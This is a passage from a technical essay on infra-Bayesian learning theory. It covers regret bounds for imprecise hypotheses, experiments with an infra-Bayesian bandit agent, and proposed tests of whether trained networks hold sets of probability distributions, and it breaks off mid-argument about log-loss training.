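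Even so, a learner that meets the modest benchmark need not be pessimistic. Several hypotheses can be true of the same environment, and a learner with low regret against all of them gets about as much reward as the most favourable true one guarantees. Suppose arm A's average reward is always 0.9, and this is one of the agent's hypotheses. The agent must then get nearly 0.9 on average to have low regret, even though the vaguer hypothesis of "at least 0.6" is also true.

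An agent with the prior over imprecise hypotheses described earlier chooses the policy with the highest weighted sum of lower expectations, which also minimises its weighted sum of regrets. If some algorithm keeps regret below $cN^p$ for every hypothesis, the agent's weighted sum of regrets is at most $cN^p$. Regret is never negative, so the agent's regret against a hypothesis with weight $w$ is at most $cN^p/w$. By the definition above, the agent therefore learns every hypothesis with positive weight, though it may take a long time to learn those with very small weights.

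### Irreversible mistakes

No such guarantee is possible if the agent must risk an irreversible mistake to learn which hypothesis is true. Suppose an agent must choose one of two doors and cannot come back. One door leads to a reward of 1 in every later round and the other leads to no reward, and the agent has one hypothesis for each arrangement. Whatever it does, it has at least an even chance of picking the wrong door under one of the hypotheses. Its regret under that hypothesis is at least half the number of later rounds, so this pair of hypotheses is not learnable.

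Learning theorists call such choices traps. They are a problem for learners with precise hypotheses too, and an agent cannot tell from a credal set which door is safe. The results below mostly avoid traps by assuming that the agent's situation resets. In a bandit problem, the same arms are available in every round with the same credal sets. The environment can respond to what the agent did earlier, but it cannot reduce an arm's expected reward below that arm's lower expectation. Kosoy leaves problems with a lasting state to future work. Appel and Kosoy allow a state that changes within an episode but resets before the next one, so a mistake can ruin at most one episode.

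### Learning when part of the world never settles

Kosoy's 2024 work applies to problems in which some quantities are stable and others are unpredictable. In one example, a city chooses the timing of its traffic lights every day. The residents of one neighbourhood take one road to the beach or another to the cinema. Their expected total number of trips is an unknown constant, but the split between the two roads can change for any reason, including the timing of the lights. A third road crosses both and has its own constant expected traffic. Each hypothesis specifies the two constants and allows every possible split.

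The reward is minus the total time that drivers spend waiting. If the beach road's light is red for 30 seconds in every 120 and the cinema road's light is red for 60, drivers wait an average of 3.75 seconds on the beach road and 15 seconds on the cinema road. The lower expectation for this timing is therefore the expected reward when everyone goes to the cinema.

Ordinary bandit algorithms don't fit this problem. Some assume that each timing has a stable average result, which the changing split rules out. Others allow results to change but need either a limited number of arms or a regular relation between the arm and the reward. Here there are infinitely many timings, and drivers might all change roads when a red light becomes one second longer.

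Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB (for "imprecise upper confidence bound"), starts with every hypothesis in the class. It chooses the one with the highest guaranteed reward and plays that hypothesis's best arm repeatedly. It then averages the outcomes, discards the hypotheses that conflict with the average by more than chance would explain, and repeats the process with those that remain. If the outcomes fit the chosen hypothesis on average, the agent earns about the reward it guarantees or more. Otherwise, the agent has evidence against that hypothesis.

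This procedure still works when the split changes, because the expected total number of leisure trips is the same under every split. The average total over many days therefore approaches the true constant, even if the average for each road never converges.

The proof relies on this structure. Each credal set must consist of all the distributions whose expected outcome satisfies certain linear equations, and the unknown parameters must enter those equations linearly. With some further conditions on the reward function, the regret is at most

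$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{R}{S}\,D_Z^{2}\,D_W^{5/6}\sqrt N+D_Z^2C\right).$$

Here $D_Z$ is the dimension of the space of unknown parameters, $D_W$ is the number of independent equations and $C$ is the range of the reward. $R$ measures how unevenly the equations respond to the parameters. $S$ measures the angle at which the solutions of the equations meet the boundary of the possible outcomes, and a small angle makes learning harder. The $\tilde O$ omits constants and logarithmic factors. Apart from these factors, quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound on average regret. If hypotheses with different optimal arms also make clearly different predictions, regret grows only with the logarithm of $N$.

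Replacing equations with inequalities can make learning much harder. Kosoy constructs a family of hypotheses that approaches a set of inequalities in $D$ dimensions, and shows that regret must grow at least as fast as $N^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$. With $D=21$ this is $N^{0.9}$. Ignoring constants, average regret would fall only to about a quarter of its starting value after a million rounds, whereas it would fall to a thousandth if regret grew as $\sqrt N$. The two-arm example above avoided this problem because it had only two hypotheses. So whether an agent can learn imprecise beliefs in practice depends a lot on their shape.

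Whether the hypotheses can be usefully imprecise also depends on what the agent observes. If the agent sees only a reward, a linear equation either fixes the expected reward exactly or doesn't constrain it at all. The hypotheses can be usefully imprecise only if the agent sees more, such as traffic counts, or if the hypotheses also constrain other features of the reward, such as its spread.

IUCB must be given the reward function, the form of the equations and the range of possible parameters in advance. Its guarantee also depends on a setting chosen to suit the number of rounds. Kosoy's analysis does not cover computing time and leaves open when an efficient version exists. To choose an arm, IUCB has to search all the remaining hypotheses for the one with the highest maximin value, which could be very slow.

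### Turning hypotheses into bettors

Appel and Kosoy drop the requirement for linear equations and let a hypothesis assign any credal set to each arm. Their method separates forecasting from choosing an arm.

The forecasts come from a simulated prediction market in which each hypothesis has a bettor with some wealth. In every round, the algorithm sets odds on the possible outcomes of each arm. If the odds fall outside a hypothesis's credal set, its bettor bets against them, and the outcome changes each bettor's wealth. The algorithm chooses the odds so that total wealth stays the same whatever happens. The bettor for a true hypothesis would profit reliably if the odds kept falling outside its credal set, but its wealth can't exceed the total, so the odds must mostly stay close to that set.

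For a finite class $\mathcal H$, the squared distances between the odds and the true credal set add up to at most

$$\ln\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta}$$

over all rounds, with probability at least $1-\delta$. (The distance is the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common.) With a million hypotheses and $\delta=0.01$, this limit is only about 19. The market therefore needs surprisingly little data, but it has to keep track of a million bettors.

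A forecast can fall inside the true credal set and still be too optimistic. Suppose that under the true hypothesis, an arm's average reward is at least 0.7. Its actual average is 0.8, but the market keeps forecasting 0.9. This forecast is consistent with the hypothesis, but the agent may keep playing the arm because it expects more reward than it gets. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor that profits when the market overestimates rewards.

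To choose an arm, the agent has to balance reward against information. Let $\hat r(x)$ be the reward that the market forecasts for arm $x$, and let $d_H(x)$ be the distance from the market's forecast to the credal set $H(x)$. One form of the authors' "decision-estimation coefficient" is

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{H\in\mathcal H}\Big(v_H-\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi}[\hat r(x)]-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi}[d_H(x)^2]\Big).$$

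The agent chooses $\pi$, the probabilities with which it plays each arm. The first two terms give the reward it would forgo if $H$ were true. The last term offsets this loss for arms whose outcomes would help show that $H$ is false, and $\gamma$ sets how much that information counts. A low coefficient means that the agent can always find arms that either yield nearly as much reward as every hypothesis guarantees or help show that the hypotheses guaranteeing more are false.

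With the best choice of $\gamma$, the coefficient depends on how much forecasting error the agent must tolerate. The class is learnable if a good enough forecaster exists and the coefficient falls at least as fast as some fixed power of that error. If the coefficient falls more slowly than every such power, no algorithm can learn the class. The exact rate of learning is less certain. For example, when the coefficient falls as the square root of the error, the upper bound on regret grows as $N^{3/4}$ and the lower bound as $N^{1/2}$, ignoring the regret that forecasting adds.

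The market's forecast for each arm is a single distribution, even though the hypotheses behind it are credal sets. Appel and Kosoy also prove that the worst-case coefficient is the same whether the forecasts are precise or imprecise. A system can therefore learn imprecise hypotheses while making only precise forecasts, which matters for the search for imprecise beliefs in networks. The system's imprecision would affect how it weighs evidence and which arms it chooses.

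The theory improves two earlier bounds. For problems like the traffic example, the bound on regret now grows with the dimension of the hypothesis space instead of its square. For problems with episodes, the authors bound regret by

$$\tilde O\big(L\sqrt{K^3AT}\big),$$

where $L$ is the length of an episode, $K$ the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $T$ the number of episodes. The previous best bound grew as $T^{2/3}$.

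The agent must again know the reward function and the class of hypotheses in advance. The basic version also needs to know the number of rounds, but the standard method of restarting it over longer and longer periods removes this requirement. Appel and Kosoy say that their algorithm for episodes is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether a fast one could match its dependence on $T$. To make each forecast in the market, the algorithm must minimise a convex function, which gradient descent can do. But those gradient steps would only calculate a forecast from hypotheses the designer had already supplied.

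### Learning which outcomes are possible

Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studies a simpler kind of imprecision, in which each hypothesis gives a set of possible labels and no probabilities. For example, a messaging app might learn which emojis could plausibly follow a conversation. In each round, the learner sees an input $x$, predicts a set of labels $\alpha$ and then sees the actual label $y$. If the true hypothesis is $h^*$, the prediction is correct when

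$$y\in\alpha\subseteq h^*(x).$$

The prediction must include what happened and must not include anything that the true hypothesis rules out. The second condition prevents the learner from succeeding by always predicting every label.

Kosoy proves that, for every class of hypotheses, the best learner's worst-case number of mistakes over $N$ rounds either stays below a fixed limit, grows as $\sqrt N$ or equals $N$, apart from logarithmic factors. The $\sqrt N$ case doesn't occur in the standard theory, where each input has one correct label.

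A class with two labels, 0 and 1, shows where the extra group comes from. Each hypothesis says that one special input always has the label 1 and that every other input can have either label. The learner doesn't know which input is special. Suppose an adversary repeatedly shows the same input with the label 1. If the learner keeps predicting "0 or 1", the input may turn out to be the special one, which would make all those predictions mistakes. If the learner predicts "only 1", the adversary can label the input 0, which makes that prediction a mistake, and then move on to a new input.

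The adversary can do this with $\sqrt N$ inputs, showing each one up to $\sqrt N$ times. The learner either keeps predicting "0 or 1" for one of them throughout or makes a mistake on every one, so it makes at least about $\sqrt N$ mistakes in both cases. If the learner could see the full set of possible labels after each round, it would need to make only one mistake. Without that feedback, it never directly observes that a label is impossible, only that the label has not occurred yet.

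The learner must know the class of hypotheses in advance, and at least one hypothesis in the class must allow everything that happens. Kosoy reports that early attempts suggest standard methods don't work for removing the second condition. The algorithm with the fewest mistakes also needs to know the number of rounds and considers every possible set of labels each round. With 50 emojis, there are about $10^{15}$ sets. A second algorithm keeps a weight for each hypothesis and includes a label if hypotheses with enough total weight allow it. For a finite class, its mistakes grow at most as $\sqrt{N\log|\mathcal H|}$, apart from a factor that depends on the sets of labels involved. Kosoy gives no running time for either algorithm.

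Two later papers study an easier task, in which the learner names only one label. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) bounds the number of mistakes and gives a version of its algorithm that doesn't require the number of rounds in advance. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) compares learners that see the whole set of acceptable labels with learners that never find out whether their own answer was acceptable. Both tasks still fall short of learning a credal set, because the hypotheses contain no probabilities.

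### An agent that runs

Aryal and colleagues built a working infra-Bayesian agent for small problems. It stores its beliefs as a finite list of a-measures, the scaled distributions with offsets described earlier, and applies the infra-Bayesian update to each one. It does not use a neural network or gradient descent.

The list can be finite because the agent needs only the corners of its set of a-measures. The value of a bet changes linearly across the set, so the lowest value occurs at a corner. The update is linear too, so it never creates new corners. The list can still become very long when the agent has a prior over many imprecise hypotheses. Combining 30 hypotheses with two corners each could produce $2^{30}$ corners, about a billion.

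As a check, the researchers gave the agent a single a-measure containing the same hypotheses as an ordinary Bayesian agent. The two agents behaved identically on four bandit problems.

In another test, the first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change in every round for reasons the agent doesn't know. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It would keep playing the second arm even if the first had paid more in every previous round, because an adversary might be trying to lure it into switching.

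The agent has only one hypothesis in this test, so it has nothing to learn from rewards and meets the maximin benchmark from the first round. The researchers instead measure regret against the better arm in the actual environment. The infra-Bayesian agent loses at most 0.3 a round, which happens when the arms' probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. An agent that always plays the first arm could lose 0.5 a round, when the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8.

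Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme pair of probabilities, and only one of the four pairs (0.7 and 0.4) favours the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian who considered every allowed pair equally likely would also choose the second arm. The test therefore shows that a bad prior can lead to a bad choice, but not that a sensible Bayesian would do worse.

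The researchers' "trap bandit" does involve learning. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, there is nothing else to learn. In a risky world, the arm that pays more often also has a small chance of paying −1,000. The agent can continue normally after a catastrophe, so this isn't a trap in the earlier sense.

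The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm gives a reward more often, but unlike the Bayesian agents, it assigns no probability to the world being risky. The table gives the results for the Bayesian agents that always choose the arm with the highest expected reward.

| Actual chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
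| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian who is almost certain that the world is safe, but only as well as a Bayesian whose prior is correct. When most worlds are safe, its median regret is about 100 times that of the Bayesian with the correct prior.

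The regrets fit runs of 100 rounds in which the dangerous arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe. Each pull of that arm then has an expected reward of $0.7-10=-9.3$, 9.6 less than the other arm's 0.3. On this reading, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the dangerous arm once in a typical risky run, while the Bayesian with the wrong prior pulled it more than 60 times. In a typical safe run, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent must have pulled it in 99 rounds out of 100. The agent avoided the better arm because that arm might have been dangerous, so it gathered almost no evidence that the arm was safe.

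With the same figures, the comparison depends heavily on the prior. If a Bayesian knows which arm gives a reward more often and assigns probability $q$ to the world being risky, that arm's expected reward is $0.7-10q$, which is below 0.3 whenever $q$ is above 4%. A Bayesian who started with a prior of 10% or 50% would therefore also avoid the arm once it had identified it. The prior of 1% is low enough to make the Bayesian reckless, and it is wrong by a factor of 99 when most worlds are risky.

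The experiments show that a program can represent imprecise beliefs, update them and act on them. They also show that an agent with such beliefs has an advantage when its designer has no idea how likely a catastrophe is and cares mostly about the worst case. They are much weaker evidence that the agent would do better in general. Aryal and colleagues note that the agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and that their program handles only finite sets of outcomes and small sets of hypotheses.

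They also leave open how to combine the method with function approximation, in which an adjustable function such as a neural network replaces an explicit list of beliefs. That step would connect this work to gradient training. In these experiments, the researchers wrote both the imprecise hypotheses and the maximin rule into the program, so the results cannot show whether training would produce either.

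## What would show that a trained network holds a set of distributions?

Aryal and colleagues could look up their agent's beliefs in its program, but gradient descent produces only a list of weights, so researchers have to infer a trained network's beliefs from its behavior or activations. Three kinds of evidence could support the claim that a network holds a credal set. The network might output a set, its activations might encode a set that later computation uses, or its choices might fit a set of distributions but no single distribution. Any one of these can occur without the others.

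### A set in the output

A network's reports of its uncertainty are the easiest evidence to collect, but it can report a range without holding a set of distributions. A credal predictor outputs a set because its designer chose that format, and it would do so whatever it had learned. A language model that answers "between 20% and 60%" may simply be imitating the many such answers in its training data.

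Under some definitions of belief, a model that only imitates imprecise reports would still count as believing them. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) follows the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel in saying that a language model believes a statement if it consistently outputs that statement, or similar ones, when asked directly. By this definition, a model that always answers "between 20% and 60%" believes that the probability is in that range. But a model with a precise belief can also give a vague report, so even perfectly consistent reports would not show that the belief is imprecise.

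Keeling and Street (2024) set a stricter standard in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. They argue that researchers who attribute degrees of confidence to a language model usually mean a real internal state that helps to cause its behaviour, and they doubt that current methods track such a state. One method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. The spread of those answers is weak evidence of a credal set because it depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. If a model says "yes" with probability 0.75 at temperature 1, it says "yes" with probability 0.9 at temperature 0.5 and about 0.63 at temperature 2.

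Keeling and Street suggest avoiding this distortion by sampling at the temperature used in training, usually 1, without excluding even very unlikely words. They still know of no mechanism that would make the spread of answers match the model's confidence. Even if the two did match, the answers would form one distribution, which averages to a single number, as a second-order distribution does.

The lack of a reported set is weak evidence too, as the precise forecasts of the prediction-market algorithm showed.

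### A set in the activations

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue for looking inside the network. Bets can reveal a person's beliefs, but they work poorly on a language model, which can't receive a payment and may have no stable preferences. However, researchers can read and edit all of the model's activations. They often use a probe, a small separate model trained to read some property off the activations.

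Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They had true-or-false beliefs and precise degrees of belief in mind, so the requirements need some changes to fit a credal set.

Accuracy means that the readings are mostly right on questions whose answers the model should have learned. This is a weak test on its own. In earlier work, the same two philosophers examined probes that separated true statements from false ones, and found that accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy is an even weaker test for credal sets, because the interval from 0 to 1 contains every possible chance and so is never wrong. *Are language models rational?* (2024) treats truth as the standard that distinguishes beliefs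 from other representations, but a credal set would also need a standard that penalises needless width.

Coherent readings for a precise belief give E and not-E probabilities that sum to 1, while for a credal set the lower probability of E and the *upper* probability of not-E must sum to 1. If E ranges from 0.2 to 0.6, for example, not-E must range from 0.4 to 0.8. Even correct bounds for every event can leave out information about the full set. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, heads and tails both range from 0 to 1 for a coin of unknown bias, and those bounds omit the fact that the two chances always sum to 1. A probe would have to recover such relationships as well.

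Uniformity means that the same probe works across subjects such as coins, elections and the weather. Herrmann and Levinstein include it mainly because researchers could not do much with a representation that changed from one subject to the next.

How a network uses an interval matters most here, because a network with a precise belief may also encode one. For example, a Bayesian who is told that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.2 and 0.6 has to represent both ends of that range to average over it, and a probe might find them.

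Editing the activations could distinguish the two cases. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Marks and Tegmark changed activations that seemed to encode truth into ones that seemed to encode falsehood, then checked whether the model's answers changed. A researcher could lower the bottom of the encoded range for the chance of heads from 0.2 to 0.1 and leave the top at 0.6. The most a maximin agent would pay for a ticket worth 1 on heads should then fall from 0.2 to 0.1, while the most it would pay for a ticket worth 1 on tails should stay at 0.4. A Bayesian who treats every chance in the range as equally likely would change both prices, from 0.4 to 0.35 for heads and from 0.6 to 0.65 for tails.

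This experiment assumes that the network has degrees of belief. Keeling and Street consider the evidence for that inconclusive in language models. For example, a probe that predicts which statements are true might be detecting something more like a desire that happens to correlate with truth.

### A set in the choices

Those two prices also give a test that doesn't require access to activations. Suppose an agent's probability for some event E ranges from 0.2 to 0.6. If it buys a ticket worth 1 on E at a price of $x$, its lower expectation is $0.2-x$. Declining is worth 0, so under the maximin rule it buys only below 0.2. The lowest probability of not-E is 0.4, so it buys a ticket on not-E only below 0.4.

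An agent with a precise belief $p$ would buy the first ticket at any price below $p$ and the second at any price below $1-p$, so its limits sum to 1. The imprecise agent's limits sum to only 0.6, so no single probability gives both. The difference of 0.4 is the width of its interval. The test needs both tickets, because a limit of 0.2 on the first alone would fit a precise belief of 0.2.

The agent also refuses both sides of some bets. It would sell the ticket on E only above 0.6, so at any price between 0.2 and 0.6 it neither buys nor sells. A precise agent always finds at least one side acceptable, because one side's expected gain is the other's expected loss.

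A sum below 1 rules out a single distribution, but it doesn't establish a set. The agent might just be bad at pricing tickets. Nehring (2016) raises a similar possibility about Ellsberg's urn, where people's choices might come from using probabilities incoherently or from having different attitudes to risk for different sources of uncertainty. To support a set, the two limits should predict the agent's other choices. If a bet pays $a$ on E and $b$ on not-E, its lower expectation is

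$$\min(0.2a+0.8b,\;0.6a+0.4b).$$

The agent should therefore pay up to 1.8 for a bet that pays 1 on E and 3 on not-E. It should pay up to 1 for both tickets together, even though it would pay a total of only 0.6 if it bought them separately. Nehring also warns that a mathematical representation of choices summarizes them but doesn't explain them. A network could pass all of these checks without storing anything that resembles a set, which is a reason to look at its activations as well.

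A network trained to earn rewards suits this test better than a language model does, because training made its behavior depend partly on the payoffs.

### The minimax obstacle

The two-ticket test fails if the agent treats both tickets as parts of one task. Suppose it must name both limits in advance. A random draw then sets each price somewhere between 0 and 1, with every price equally likely whether or not E happens, and the agent buys any ticket priced below its limit. If the limits are $a$ for E and $b$ for not-E, and E has probability $p$, the expected payoff is

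$$pa+(1-p)b-\frac{a^2+b^2}{2}.$$

Limits of 0.2 and 0.4 guarantee the agent only 0.18, with the worst case at $p=0.6$. Limits of 0.5 and 0.5 earn 0.25 whatever $p$ is, because a change in $p$ raises one ticket's expected payout as much as it lowers the other's. No other limits guarantee as much, so the maximin agent names 0.5 for both tickets, as would a precise agent that gave E a probability of 0.5.

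This follows from the minimax theorem. Let $U(\pi,p)$ be the expected payoff of policy $\pi$ under distribution $p$, and let $C$ be the credal set. Under the conditions below,

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{p\in C}U(\pi,p)=\min_{p\in C}\max_{\pi}U(\pi,p).$$

The left side is the most the agent can guarantee. The right side is what it would earn if it knew the distribution but an opponent had picked the worst one for it, called the least favourable distribution, $p^*$. No policy earns more than this common value against $p^*$, and the maximin policy earns at least this value against every member of $C$, including $p^*$, so it is a best response to $p^*$. In the example, a precise agent with its best limits earns $(p^2+(1-p)^2)/2$, which is lowest at $p^*=0.5$.

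On a single task with fixed payoffs, an imprecise agent can behave just like a precise agent with suitably pessimistic beliefs. Switching from maximin to another sensible decision rule doesn't make the two much easier to tell apart. *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947) shows that, under weak conditions, every decision procedure has a Bayesian alternative that does at least as well whatever the truth is. *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* (Kuzmics, 2017) concludes that anyone who follows Wald's approach always chooses as if maximising expected utility under one probability distribution, even if their preferences between options don't fit one.

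Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, find the same thing in financial markets. Economists have used imprecise beliefs to explain why many people stay out of the stock market, since a maximin trader refuses to buy or sell over a range of prices. But if the trader can set a schedule of purchases for every price in advance, its choices fit a single distribution in its credal set.

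With finitely many options and outcomes, the theorem holds if the agent may choose at random, the credal set is closed and convex, and the distribution cannot depend on how the agent's random choice turns out. The payoff must also be an ordinary expected value, so that mixing policies or distributions averages their payoffs.

Troffaes's coin example shows why it matters whether the chooser can randomise. A maximin chooser took a sure 2.35, which is not the best option for any single chance of heads. If the chooser can randomise, it can take the bet that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails with probability 0.8, and the bet that pays 4 on tails with probability 0.2. This mixture has an expected payoff of 2.4 on both heads and tails, so the chooser no longer takes the sure 2.35. A precise agent that believes the chance of heads is 0.4 could choose the same mixture, because it values both bets at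 2.4 and no other option higher. Howard Raiffa argued against Ellsberg in 1961 that a randomising device can turn this kind of uncertainty into ordinary risk, as *Randomize at your own Risk* recounts.

Convexity matters because the least favourable distribution may be a mixture. If the agent in the ticket example considered only the probabilities 0.2 and 0.6, its set would not include 0.5, which is a mixture of the two.

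The condition on random choice often fails in infra-Bayesianism, which does not assume that an agent can randomise in private. Without a private coin, Ingrid declined all of Omega's bets, and declining them all is not the best choice under any single distribution in which the answers are independent of her choice. A researcher who lets an agent randomise in private may therefore hide an imprecise belief.

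### Varying the payoffs

The least favourable distribution depends on the payoffs, whereas a precise agent's belief about E shouldn't change when a prize changes. Suppose both payoffs of Troffaes's 3-or-2 bet rise by 0.01. The maximin agent keeps the same 80:20 mixture, but a precise agent with a belief of 0.4 now takes the improved bet every time. To keep imitating the maximin agent, its belief would have to fall to 0.398. With the two tickets offered separately, the belief would have to shift much more, from 0.2 to 0.6. When testing a network, the change in payoffs should be larger than the network's ordinary noise, since a network that picks almost at random between similar options would also mix them.

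Varying the payoffs helps only if the agent treats each set of payoffs as its own problem. Experimenters often ask people many questions and pay for one at random. *Experimental Elicitation of Ambiguity Attitude* shows that if the experimenter picks the question after the event has happened, a maximin subject's answers will fit a single probability. In Monet and Vergopoulos's (2023) theory, picking the question first gives subjects a reason to answer truthfully.

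But drawing the question first doesn't work on an agent that sticks to the plan it would have made before the draw. Greinecker and Kuzmics make this point about agents that update as Hanany and Klibanoff propose, and it also applies to infra-Bayesian agents. After seeing one ticket, such an agent stays consistent with its plan by still counting what it would have earned from the other. It may therefore keep its limits at 0.5 and 0.5, which would hide its imprecision.

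Herrmann and Levinstein note that researchers can reset a language model so that each conversation starts from the same state, with no memory of earlier ones. Researchers can therefore show one copy only the ticket on E and another only the ticket on not-E, which they can't do with a human subject. This prevents the network from combining the tickets during the test, though it may still act on a plan for both that it learned in training.

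### Precise agents that fail the ticket test

Even with separate tickets, some precise agents have limits that sum to less than 1. The table compares an imprecise agent with three agents that each give E a probability of 0.4. It lists the highest price each would pay for tickets worth 1.

| Agent | E | Not-E | Both together | Heads on a fair coin | E, if a fixed rule picks the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
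| imprecise, 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| precise, each purchase costs 0.2 in effort | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| precise, risk-averse | 0.30 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| precise, suspicious of offers | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

A cost of acting gives an agent with precise beliefs exactly the same price limits as an imprecise agent. In a language model, a habit of answering "decline" could have the same effect. Bets on the fair coin reveal either cause, because an imprecise agent has no reason to underpay when it knows the odds. Another control is to charge as much for declining as for buying.

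The risk-averse agent in the table, which starts with wealth of 1 and values its total wealth by the logarithm, also underpays for the fair coin. Greinecker and Kuzmics note that a trader with imprecise beliefs can look like a precise one with much stronger risk aversion, so prices alone may not distinguish the two. A better control, as in Ellsberg's urn, uses no prices and has the agent choose between a ticket on E and a lottery with a known chance of winning the same prize. Risk aversion doesn't affect this choice, so the risk-averse agent switches to the lottery once its chance of winning exceeds 0.4 when the ticket is on E, and 0.6 when it is on not-E. The imprecise agent switches at 0.2 and 0.4. Since both options now require an action, this version also removes most of the cost of acting.

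The suspicious agent believes whoever offers a bet knows more than it does. Suppose it thinks the two tickets are equally likely to be offered, but that E has a probability of 0.2 if someone offers the ticket on E and 0.6 if someone offers the ticket on not-E. Its overall probability for E is 0.4, but its limits match those of the imprecise agent. Greinecker and Kuzmics give an extreme case, a precise trader who believes the price always equals the asset's expected value and therefore has no reason to trade at any price.

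To control for suspicion, the researcher can choose the ticket by a rule plainly unrelated to E, such as alphabetical order. A random draw would also remove the suspicion, but the agent could then plan for both tickets again. The researcher can also ask for a forecast of E after each offer, which should move between 0.2 and 0.6 if the agent is suspicious.

This control can remove real imprecision too. Ingrid's credal set was about how Omega chose its questions, so she would start betting if she learned that it chose them in alphabetical order. The test should therefore use an event whose chance is unknown for some other reason, such as a coin of unknown bias.

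An agent may also misunderstand the task. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) found in laboratory experiments that people's choices partly reflected an incomplete understanding of the problem, and that further explanation made their choices fit models of ambiguity aversion better. Researchers who test a network should first check that it handles bets with known odds correctly.

### What the excluded branch would have paid

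None of these tests distinguishes infra-Bayesianism from other theories of imprecise belief. To tell them apart, researchers need to see how the agent chooses after it observes something. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should change over time, though they call Bayes' rule the standard example. If researchers required beliefs to follow Bayes' rule, they would wrongly conclude that an infra-Bayesian network had no beliefs.

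After learning that the ball drawn from the urn was not yellow, the infra-Bayesian agent bet on black if yellow would have paid 1 and on red if yellow would have paid nothing. A researcher can repeat the task with yellow's prize $k$ set between 0 and 1, keeping the news and the remaining bets the same. A precise agent should ignore $k$, and so should an agent that applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in its set. The infra-Bayesian agent values red at 1/3 and black at $2k/3$, so it switches from red to black once $k$ exceeds 1/2. If it can randomise in private, it bets on black with probability $k$.

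A network might also react to $k$ because irrelevant numbers in its input distract it. To check for this, the researcher can add a known number of green balls with their own prize and tell the agent that the ball is neither yellow nor green. The green balls' prize adds the same amount to the offset for every possible urn, so it shouldn't affect an infra-Bayesian agent's choice. A distractible network might respond to both prizes.

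Suspicion could also lead a precise agent to this result. The agent might think that anyone who promises a large prize for yellow expects few yellow balls, and therefore more black ones, so it would move towards black as $k$ rose. To prevent this, yellow's prize should also follow a rule that has nothing to do with the urn.

If a network passes with these controls, it has probably kept to a plan that suits an imprecise belief. It may not store a-measures, though, because an agent that fixed its whole policy at the start, or one that updates as Hanany and Klibanoff propose, would make the same choices. Researchers could look for the offsets by editing activations. If they raised the stored offset for urns with few black balls, the network should move towards betting on black, even with the same input.

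## Does training on prediction produce a single distribution?

Most networks that make forecasts learned to do so by minimising log loss, and there is a good argument that this training leads to precise beliefs. It has four premises:

1. A forecaster minimises its expected log loss by reporting the actual probabilities.
2. If the training data come from a mixture of tasks, the forecaster with the lowest expected log loss is a Bayesian with a single prior.
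3. Training brings the network close to this best forecaster.
4. After training, the network receives inputs like those in its training data.

If all four are true, the network makes the same forecasts as a Bayesian with precise beliefs. The first two are mathematical results, and the other two depend on the network and its training. Matching forecasts don't establish that the network *holds* precise beliefs, because different internal states can produce the same forecasts.

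### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty that depends on what happens. The rule is proper if a forecaster minimises its expected penalty by reporting its actual probabilities. Under log loss, if an event has probability $p$ and the forecast is $q$, the expected penalty is

$$-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q).$$

Its slope with respect to $q$ is $-p/q+(1-p)/(1-q)$. This is negative when $q$ is below $p$, zero when they are equal, and positive when $q$ is above $p$, so the best forecast is $p$.

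Some natural penalties are not proper. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event has probability 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.48, but a forecast of 1 has one of only 0.4. A network trained on this penalty would learn to make forecasts that are too extreme.

A forecaster with a credal set has no single probability to report, but it can still output one. If its set runs from 0.3 to 0.7, the maximin rule selects 0.5, which has an expected log loss of 0.69 under every member. If the set runs from 0.6 to 0.8, the rule selects 0.6. A proper scoring rule therefore doesn't show that a forecaster's belief was precise before it had to give a number. (Whether some other loss could make it worthwhile to report the whole set is a separate question.)

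### Two coins

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, worked out what log loss favours in meta-training, where one network trains on many tasks. For each training sequence, a program draws a task $\theta$ with probability $P(\theta)$ and generates the sequence from it. The network sees the sequence but not the task. Let $h$ be the sequence so far, $x$ the next symbol and $q(x\mid h)$ the network's forecast. At any given position in the sequence, the expected loss is

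$$-\sum_h P(h)\sum_x P(x\mid h)\ln q(x\mid h),$$

where $P$ averages over the tasks. For each history, the inner sum is the expected log loss of a forecast when the actual probabilities are $P(x\mid h)$. The best forecast is therefore

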